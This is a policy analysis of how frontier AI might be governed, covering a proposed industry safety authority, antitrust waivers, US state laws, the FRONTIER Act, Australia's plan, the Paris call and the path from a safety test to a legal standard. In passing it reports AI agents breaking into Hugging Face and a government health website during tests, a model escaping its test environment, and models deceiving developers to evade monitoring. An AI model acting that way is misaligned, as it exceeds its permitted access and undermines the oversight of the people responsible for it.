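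Unlike FINRA, the planned authority would therefore have voluntary membership and rules that the government had not approved. It might be able to fine members, but only if they agreed to this in a contract. Each founder could, for example, deposit $100 million and forfeit part of it if an arbitrator found that it had skipped a required test. The contract could also require members to give a year's notice before leaving. A company that wanted to escape the rules for its next model would then have to decide a year ahead, when it might not yet know how dangerous that model would be.

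Even a good contract would bind only the companies that signed it. Amodei accepts this limit, and Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes his view that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents principles for legislation before it discusses voluntary measures by Anthropic. Amodei has asked Congress to make risk assessments and independent audits compulsory and suggested that the government be able to block a release. Backed by such a law, the authority could look much more like FINRA.

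### Companies that pay their own examiner

Many critics think the developers should not oversee themselves at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might sincerely want safer AI and still favour the rules that cost it least. Stan reports that Bill Gates also thinks self-regulation is not enough.

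Money is the most obvious problem. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each paid a third of the budget, the authority would lose a third of its income whenever one of them left over a bad result. That risk might lead even honest staff to give a company one more chance to repeat a test, or to choose the milder of two defensible interpretations.

The founders could reduce this danger by paying for several years in advance and giving people from outside the industry a majority on the board. They could also let the authority assign each company an auditor from a list of qualified firms, which would give auditors less reason to please the developer. Under the White House accord, a company chooses its own auditor, so an auditor known for being strict may lose business.

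According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Elon Musk suggested another arrangement, in which competing laboratories would test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find flaws, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, and they would learn a great deal about a competitor's unreleased product. An independent tester would avoid both problems and could still ask engineers from several companies to suggest attacks.

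The best argument for the planned authority is that it would replace a weaker arrangement, in which developers choose their own tests and judge the results. No agency in the United States can require them to do otherwise, and an industry body could have auditors at work long before Congress agreed on a regulator. The argument is convincing as long as the authority doesn't become a reason to postpone legislation. Ya Libnan notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

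### The cost for smaller and open-weight developers

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of audits and evaluations but smaller companies can't. His objection also applies to a private standard if customers or governments begin to expect companies to follow it.

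Suppose an audit costs $2 million. That is 0.004% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year, and 4% for one that takes in $50 million. Sacks adds that the large laboratories mostly sell a single family of models, whereas many businesses use small models adapted to their own work. A firm that sold 40 such models would pay $80 million if each needed a separate audit.

The authority could avoid most of this expense by examining only models above a certain level of ability, as Hassabis proposed, and by auditing an adapted model again only if the changes might add a dangerous skill or weaken a safeguard. Most of the 40 models in the example would then need no audit. Large developers could also pay a bigger share of the authority's costs, as bigger firms usually do with industry regulators.

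Standards are harder to apply fairly to open-weight models. A closed model that could help with a serious cyber-attack may be acceptable if filters and monitoring prevent people from using it that way. Anyone who downloads the weights of an equally able open model can remove its safeguards, so an auditor would have to judge it without them and might fail it while passing the closed model. Open-weight developers could reasonably complain that such a standard favours the three closed-model companies that wrote it, but the open model would pose a greater risk. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and customise.

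Much therefore depends on who decides what counts as a frontier model. The founders could set the threshold low enough to impose costs on rivals whose models pose little danger, or so high that it leaves out a capable open-weight model, which could then take their customers. Published criteria based on measured ability would help, particularly if smaller companies could comment on them and appeal decisions.

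Cohere, a Canadian AI company, objects mainly to who gets to participate. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* shows that Cohere will work with its larger rivals in a wider group. It has pledged, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and six governments, to develop and follow common technical standards. The founders could answer much of this criticism by giving companies like Cohere a real vote on the authority's rules, though reaching agreement would probably take longer.

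### Meta's opposition

Zuckerberg disagrees with the three founders about the need for coordination. He argues, in Fladgate's summary, that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. The argument has some merit, because a company whose model caused a disaster could lose its customers, face lawsuits and see its share price collapse. It therefore has a reason to test carefully even if nobody requires it to.

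But the incentive is too weak for the worst risks. A company can lose no more than it owns, while an engineered epidemic could do far more damage than any company could pay for. Competition weakens the incentive further, since an early release brings quick profits and the disaster may never happen. A company can also misjudge a danger even when it has every reason to get it right, as happened when agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

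Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the White House accord, but it refused to sign the EU's Code. It seems to accept general advice and internal controls more readily than detailed outside rules. If Meta stayed out of the authority, it could copy the useful parts of the standards without waiting for an auditor before each release. The founders would then have to accept the disadvantage of waiting for audits or relax their own rules.

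### The request for an antitrust waiver

American antitrust law prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two AI developers that agreed to raise their prices would clearly break it. An agreement to release powerful models more slowly also limits what customers can buy, even if the companies intend it to prevent an accident.

Amodei wanted the government to remove this uncertainty. In his September essay he wrote that it would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. With a narrow waiver, engineers from competing companies could discuss how a model escaped from its test environment, while a broad exemption could protect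 an agreement to keep new models off the market for months.

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. He responded on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to the Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In his view, regulation would make it harder for new firms to enter the market, and an exemption would let established firms cooperate while protected from new competitors. He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

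Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. His statement is useful evidence because OpenAI would also be liable if the talks were illegal. However, talking about safety is a smaller step than agreeing on a pace of development.

Several people who have enforced antitrust law also doubt that an exemption is needed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as arguing that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, but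 offers its own plan for structuring safety talks.

### What competitors can agree on without one

The nearest precedent is a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, in which the FTC and the Justice Department explained that companies can usually share technical information about threats, such as the signature of a piece of malware or a way to defend against it. The agencies did not extend this assurance to information about prices, costs, output or business strategy. A warning from one Forum member to another about a new jailbreak fits the precedent well.

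A common test method is probably safe too, if outsiders can use it and each company decides for itself what to do with the result. The legal risk would rise if the authority required its members to hold back any model above a certain score. Mondaq cautions that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on the pace of development, model capabilities or release timing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the launch of new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

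Amodei and Lehane may therefore both be right, but about different activities. Under existing law, the authority could write test methods, qualify auditors and collect incident reports. Its legal position would be much less certain if it told members when they could release a model. It could also face legal trouble for shutting out competitors. If Google, which sells cloud computing, agreed with the other founders not to host any model without the authority's certificate, a smaller developer could claim that its rivals had organised a boycott.

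Lawyers advise companies that cooperate on safety to keep making their own decisions. A body that could slow the industry, as Hassabis proposed, would have to make some of those decisions for them, so the features that would make the authority effective are also the most likely to raise antitrust objections.

FINRA has less trouble with antitrust law because a government agency supervises it. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to commission rates fixed by the exchange, since Congress had given the SEC authority over them. When the AI companies dropped federal oversight from their plan, they gave up a possible legal defence as well as a source of power. The White House accord is voluntary, so it can't exempt them from antitrust law, though thezvi, in *AI #188*, reads it as permission for the laboratories to meet and agree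 on safety standards.

The lawyer Evan Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. For example, the founders could use the Justice Department's business-review process to describe a specific arrangement, such as a shared cyber test with a 30-day delay for any model that fails, and ask whether the department would challenge it. A favourable answer would greatly reduce the risk of a federal case, although a private company could still sue.

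A government could also order the delay. If a law required every developer to wait 30 days after a failed test, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would not have to agree to slow down, and Meta would have to wait as well.

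## Laws and pledges outside the EU that could adopt a common standard

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but these mainly require each large company to publish its own safety framework and follow it. No American law yet requires a developer to wait after a failed test. A common standard could still gain legal force through the state laws, because some clauses refer to recognised standards and others let officials or auditors choose which rules to apply. Australia plans to go further than these states. In Paris in November 2026, a group of governments and developers promised to agree on common ways of testing models.

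### Making a company follow its own rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must manage "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model can create this risk by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping its developer's or user's control, or by carrying out a cyber-attack without meaningful human oversight. Hacking by a criminal who directs the model throughout seems to fall outside the definition, although a company's own framework can cover it.

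Suppose one developer's framework rules out releasing any model that takes over a practice network in more than 5 of 10 attempts, while a rival's framework allows up to 9. Both build a model that succeeds 7 times. Only the first developer would break Californian law by releasing its model. A strict promise is therefore legally riskier than a lax one, which gives companies a reason to write their frameworks loosely.

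The first developer could also change its promise. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework. The developer could raise its limit to 9, release the model and explain the change four weeks later. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release, so critics might notice the higher limit sooner.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every ten and a half minutes. The EU could fine the same developer up to $1.5 billion. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's approach but allow higher penalties for repeat violations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the Illinois figures. Two other California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with auditors.

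| Law | Who it covers | When it takes effect | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
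| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want the state's recognition | Criteria due by January 2028 | None | Loss of recognition |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors that check compliance with state law | January 2029 | None | Removal from the state register and referral for enforcement |

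Only the state attorney general can seek these penalties from developers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California lets employees sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring also counts, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so under this definition the company would probably have had to report the break-in only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI. The federal definition of a control incident, published in October 2026, does not require injury.

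### How the state laws refer to outside standards

SB 53 requires a company to describe in its framework how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Illinois's *SB0315* contains the same clause. A company can satisfy the clause without adopting any particular standard. For example, it could write that it follows ISO/IEC 42001 for record-keeping and designs its own cyber tests.

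If a company wrote in its framework that it ran a test designed by the UK institute before every release, it would have to do so, because the law requires it to comply with its framework. This requirement can make a voluntary standard binding on one company at a time. Each company still decides which standards to include and can later remove them.

California's Office of Emergency Services can adopt a standard without waiting for companies to choose one, but only for incident reports. It may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are roughly equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal text instead of California's reporting rules. If it then fails to follow that text, it violates California law, even if the text is only voluntary guidance.

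The incident practices that the US centre, the NSA and CISA published in October are an obvious candidate. They define incidents more broadly than California does, but they make reporting to the centre voluntary, and the Office would have to decide whether they are strict enough overall. If the Office designated them, a developer that opted in would face penalties for not following them, even though no federal agency enforces them.

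California's Department of Technology has a weaker power over who the law covers. By January 2027, and every year after that, it must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider thresholds in international standards, align with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes, and favour definitions that outsiders can verify. Only the legislature can change the definitions. If a new training method produced dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, the law would not cover them until legislators amended it.

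### Who checks the companies

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets the law's definition of a large developer, whichever is later. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts of interest. They assess the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the state.

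These audits will make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but they won't test whether the framework is good enough. In the example of the two developers, an auditor could pass both if each had kept to its own limit. Illinois also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Officials could use these summaries to learn about a dangerous model that a company doesn't plan to sell, which the EU's duties may not cover.

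California has regulated auditors without requiring audits of frontier developers. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider existing standards from government agencies and standards bodies, align its criteria with auditing standards where practicable, and hold working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

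A verifier may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Hiring a verifier gives a developer a modest legal benefit. If someone sues the developer over harm caused by its model, the fact that it had an audit under one of the agency's standards is relevant evidence, although it doesn't decide the case. A developer that expects lawsuits may well find an audit worth the money.

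AB 1405 has a more direct link to future standards. From 2029, only auditors on the state's register may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with Californian law. This probably includes voluntary audits of a developer's compliance with SB 53. Under the main rules, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must disclose which standards they apply, including any from ISO or NIST, and keep their evidence for ten years. They can't check their own work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

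Auditors must also follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Nobody has finished a standard for testing frontier models, so at first auditors will have to rely largely on their own methods. If SC 42 published one in 2030 and it became widely recognised, registered auditors would have to use it in any audit where it was appropriate, and California would not need to pass a new law. But they would also have to use a poor standard if it became widely recognised, unless they could argue that it was inappropriate.

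### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would add the judgement that state laws leave out. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk among the bill's aims.

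The duties increase with a developer's size. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, criticizes the bill and describes its upper tiers. Large developers would publish a framework and have an independent auditor check every year that they followed it, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier. This tier covers companies that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

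The verifier would judge whether a company that followed its framework exactly would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The developer whose framework allowed 9 successful attacks in 10 could then fail even though it had followed that framework. A new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department would license verifiers and set their qualifications. NIST is part of the same department, so Commerce could require every verifier to use a common cyber test or reporting format.

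Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this kind of verification, likes that the bill does not write one test method into law. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of one whose work failed in practice. Competition should indeed improve methods, but it could do harm if developers shop around for the most lenient verifier. The threat of losing a licence may not prevent this, because catastrophes are rare. If a lenient verifier approved ten models, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster that year, there would be about a 90% chance that no disaster occurred and the verifier's record looked perfect.

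Commerce would therefore have to judge verifiers on more than outcomes. It could have a second verifier repeat some tests, or compare verifiers' approvals with reports of near misses. The bill allows for the possibility that the market could work badly, since it requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to examine the verifiers' capacity and independence every year.

The newsletter's main objection is that too few firms will qualify as verifiers, so a new developer could run out of money while waiting for an assessment. The revenue and spending limits reduce this danger for start-ups, which would not need a licensed verifier until they had grown very large. A shortage would matter more for the biggest companies. If three verifiers could each complete four assessments a year and eight developers each needed two, four of the sixteen assessments would have to wait until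 the following year.

Fathom also wants the government to be able to push companies to fix gaps early. The bill provides for emergency restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent, but a verifier might find an inadequate safeguard months before anyone could call the danger imminent. Representative Josh Gottheimer goes further and wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models, because he considers outside audits insufficient on their own. His plan would give the final judgement to a public agency, which is better suited than a paid verifier to decide how much risk is acceptable. However, the US centre would need far more staff and money to do this.

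CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company supports a bill to require outside audits. OpenAI's support makes the bill more likely to pass, but also gives smaller firms reason to examine the details.

### Whether federal law will override the states

President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. In December 2025 he ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to link some federal funding to a state's AI policy. According to Mondaq, the order can't override a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress, and the Senate had rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation earlier that year.

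The November 2026 elections make a simple ban on state AI laws less likely. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The new majority would probably want federal duties in return for limiting the states, and any bill would still need Trump's signature.

The FRONTIER Act would, with some exceptions, replace certain state rules with national ones. Congress had passed no law on the subject by the end of November 2026, and the state laws remained valid. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

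The three states have written similar laws on frontier AI, and a developer can prepare most of the same documents for each. This weakens companies' otherwise fair argument that different state rules cost money without making anyone safer. A national standard would still help by replacing three incident deadlines with one and by extending audits to developers that Illinois doesn't reach. But if Congress cancelled the state laws and left federal agencies to write the replacement later, American developers could spend years without any binding rules on frontier AI.

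### Australia's plan

Australia wants a regulator to be able to update its rules as models change. On 10 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate for compulsory protections through its planned "Australian AI Standards", which would apply to every frontier AI company that wanted to operate there. The same day, it published the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website, and called the company's disclosure of the incident inadequate.

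Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the proposed duties. A company would have to secure its models throughout development and use, identify and manage serious risks, let independent evaluators examine its models, and quickly tell the government about incidents. It would also have to publish a safety framework and keep up with new versions of the standards.

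This last duty would make the Australian plan better suited to a common cyber test than any of the American state laws. Unlike SB 53, the Australian law could require developers to pass the current version of a test and let the regulator replace that version once models became too capable for it.

A new regulator would enforce the duties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise and follow global standards as they develop. British MPs have proposed separating enforcement from testing in a similar way. Australia also belongs to the international network of institutes, so its Institute could recommend a test it had helped other governments develop. The regulator would still have to decide what result was acceptable in Australia.

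All of this is only policy so far, with no draft bill or starting date. The government hasn't decided whether to define frontier companies by computing power, capability, revenue or some other measure. It also hasn't said what counts as a serious risk or an incident, how quickly companies must report, how much access evaluators will get, or how large the "significant penalties" will be.

How authorities may use the information in incident reports is also undecided. A parliamentary committee recommended wider "limited use protections", which restrict how authorities can use information against the company that volunteered it. Without such protections, a company that discovered a near miss might not report it for fear of a fine, but very broad protections could let a careless company escape punishment by confessing. The government has agreed to explore the idea, but its announcement on the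 new duties doesn't mention it.

A developer might also leave Australia rather than comply, since the Australian market is much smaller than the EU's. Rules that follow an international standard would reduce this risk, because companies would already be doing most of the work needed to comply for other countries.

### The Paris call

The Paris call for AI safety and security is a pledge meant to create common rules. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the list of signatories on 9 November 2026, as published by the Canadian prime minister's office. It contains the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, four non-profit organisations, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

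The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the framework will draw on the work of the international network of institutes. It will focus on cyber-attacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers, and on loss of control.

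They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in one public repository. An entry might include the exact version of a model, the number of attempts, the token limit and how often the model took over a practice network. Researchers could then compare companies without searching through system cards with different layouts. This is the call's most practical promise, but if each developer decides which of its own results are sensitive, the worst ones may never reach the repository.

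Developers also promised to disclose their models' known risks, give qualified independent experts access and set up ways to shut a model down. Governments intend to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Clear liability rules could improve safety as much as a technical standard, because a company that expects to pay for damage abroad has more reason to prevent it.

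The signatories can achieve less without the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta, which BetaKit notes did not sign. Google and Meta had both made the Seoul pledges in 2024. The US Treasury Secretary and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the Paris meeting, but none of their countries was on the first list of signatories. Of the six governments that signed, only Canada and France are themselves members of the institutes' network, although Finland and the Netherlands are connected to it through the EU. The call therefore depends on methods from a network whose members have mostly not promised to use them.

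Nothing obliges the signatories to keep their word either. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's statement contains no timetable and no sanctions. If OpenAI published no results in the repository by the end of 2027, other signatories could criticise it but could not show that it had missed a deadline.

The pledge remains open to new members, and its supporters could strengthen it without waiting for the United States or China. Canada or France, for example, could make the common format a condition of government contracts. But they would have to avoid driving away countries that prefer looser arrangements. After the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchange and stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

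### A stability board, a global pact and talks with China

Canada has also proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Uuk reports that the campaign groups behind an open letter to EU leaders want the EU to support it. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 and which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired. That board coordinates financial regulators and reviews how well its members carry out agreed standards, but its decisions are not legally binding.

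If Canada's board worked the same way, it could keep a list of recommended standards and publish reviews of which countries had adopted them. For instance, it might report that five members required the common cyber test and three did not. Such reviews could put pressure on governments that had agreed to a standard and then neglected it. The board could not fine a developer, and it would need one of the testing institutes to supply its technical evidence.

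The EU wants a global pact on AI, which could go further as a treaty. Governments could promise to accept one another's test reports, use the same definition of an incident, or make certain tests compulsory. They would then have to pass domestic laws to apply these promises to companies. They could negotiate at the G20 in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency.

EU officials hope that the American elections have made agreement easier. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Congress can pass a law that matches European rules, subject to the president's veto, but only the president can negotiate a treaty, which two-thirds of the Senate must then approve. Trump has so far not supported the EU's efforts, so matching laws on narrow subjects such as incident reports seem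 more realistic before 2029 than a comprehensive treaty.

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. The channel fits Fort's earlier recommendation that the two countries begin with procedures for responding to incidents.

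If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. The two governments could reduce that danger by agreeing on which events to report, how soon, and what a warning must contain. They would find it much harder to agree on tests of dangerous abilities, because neither has much reason to let the other examine its companies' strongest unreleased models.

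## How a requirement passes from one institution to the next

Turning a new safety test into a legal duty would take several institutions, because those with the most testing experience have no enforcement powers. For example, a rule could require developers to test, before releasing a model, whether it can take over a simulated company network. The UK institute already has such a test. The requirement could pass from the institute to developers, then into the EU's Code of Practice, then to a standards body, and finally to the AI Office as regulator. No test is known to have completed all these steps, but tests and texts have completed some of them.

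### The institute shares its method

The institute would first hand over a protocol, the full instructions for running the test. It sets how many attempts a model gets, which tools and how many tokens the model may use, and how testers count a success. Other institutes would have to follow the protocol and get similar results before anyone outside Britain had reason to trust the test.

Institutes have already tried this with simpler cyber tests. The AI Security Institute describes how staff from Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two existing benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, on two open-source models. They began with baseline runs to make their set-ups consistent because, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) explains, small changes in the design of an evaluation can significantly change its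 results. The teams could download the models without asking a developer for early access, so such exercises are a good way to correct a protocol before using it on an unreleased model.

Written guidance has not got as far. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the best-practice document that the institutes' network finished in July, leaves out tests of agents, such as taking over a company network, where the model has to use tools and carry out a long series of steps. Many of the document's practices apply to agents too, and the AI Security Institute reports that the institutes' network will pay particular attention to agents next.

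The document has still moved between institutions. It builds on a NIST draft, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) presented it to Australian readers on 24 July. Governments cooperate on such texts but also compete over them. NIST said in February that the network's early consensus reflected many of the US centre's own efforts and that the centre would continue to advocate for American interests. A government whose draft becomes the common text doesn't have to change its own practice, so members could lose months arguing over whose protocol to start from.

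### Developers try the test

Each developer would then have to run the test or let the institute run it. The institute could keep the simulated network secret by using it only in its own tests and sending developers the protocol with a practice network.

Developers could also change the test set-up. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers have published with the Code's rules on drawing out a model's abilities. It notes that Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its cyber tests, so those scores are not directly comparable with results obtained under the institute's fixed limit.

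A staff shortage could delay the trial even if every company cooperated. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If the institute tested five developers' models one after another at that pace, the trial would take 20 weeks.

### The Code takes it up

The Code lists kinds of test, such as benchmarks and adversarial testing, but doesn't require any particular one. The AI Office could name the network test in a guidance note. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise that they must interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance on the AI Act. A note would therefore carry some weight without a new version of the Code, although a company could still argue that its own test was at least as good.

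Before issuing the note, the AI Office would have to decide whether the test met the Code's requirements. The score must reflect the model's ability and not a fault in the test, hold up under real conditions, and be reproducible by others. The UK institute's current network is weakest on real conditions, because nobody defends it. Secrecy is less of a problem, because the Code lets a company show that its results are reproducible by securely giving the Office its data, code and test environment.

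The Code requires "state of the art" evaluations and defines the term as going beyond best practice, so a signatory that fully followed the institutes' best-practice document might still fall short of the Code. The AI Office could prevent this by publishing a list of methods it currently considers good enough.

### A text that became a European standard

A standards body would next turn the protocol into a formal procedure, and national standards bodies would have to vote for it. Advice on protecting AI systems from attackers took about two years to reach this stage.

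British and American cyber agencies published guidelines for secure AI development in 2023. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, built on them in its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, published on 31 January 2025. The ministry planned from the start to submit the text to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI first published a technical specification, then put it through consultation and a ballot of national standards organisations (Hall, *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*).

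ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) became a European standard on 8 December, just over ten months after the British code it was based on. Britain will update its code to match, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026).

The drafters had an easier subject than the network test. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* says the work mainly concerned security risks to AI, not cyber risks from it. The standard tells a developer how to protect a model from attackers, but doesn't set a test of whether the model could carry out an attack itself. Cyber agencies around the world had also endorsed the original guidelines, so the national bodies began with a text that many governments already supported. They would not have that advantage in deciding when a model is too dangerous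 to release.

The security standard also has no link to EU law. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian edition, lists no directive or regulation as its basis, so a developer that follows it gets no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A standard for the network test could pass every vote and still give no such presumption if the Commission had not requested it or declined to cite it.

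### The regulator checks the result

If the Commission cited the standard, each developer would send the AI Office its results in its Model Report. Suppose a company reported that its model had taken over the network in 1 of 10 attempts, and the Office suspected that the company had not tried very hard. Without the people and equipment to repeat the test, the Office would have to take the company's word.

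This is one of the areas where the AI Office is more likely to gain experience. Agence Europe reported that most staff in the office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. MLex's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity, AI sets out model evaluations* (2026) summarises a July Commission plan to create an EU capacity for evaluating advanced models, with secure testing environments.

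The regulator also has to share what it learns with the institute. If a model that scored 1 in 10 later broke into a well-defended bank, the test would need correcting. *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least* (Christoph, 2026) points out that aviation and drug regulators use incident data to revise their tests, but no one has yet built a system for doing this across the AI industry.

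### How quickly the numbers go out of date

In February 2026 the UK institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with an 80% success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Length here means the time a human expert would need.

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>-fold in *t* months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length grows about 14-fold in 18 months and about 200-fold in 36 months, the time ISO and IEC normally allow for reaching a final vote.

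| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | UK institute, November 2025 | 5-fold | 23-fold |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus Research, trend since 2024 | 9-fold | 80-fold |
| 4.7 months | UK institute, February 2026 | 14-fold | 200-fold |
| 4.1 months | Fastest result when the UK institute left out one model | 21-fold | 440-fold |

The Decoder reported the figure from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used a different set-up and measured tasks at which models succeed half the time, so its estimate is a useful check on the institute's.

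The range in the last column is wide, and the true value could fall outside it. The AI Security Institute warns that its curve is not a prediction. Its suite contains only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the institute has timed few people on them. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend, and the institute could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

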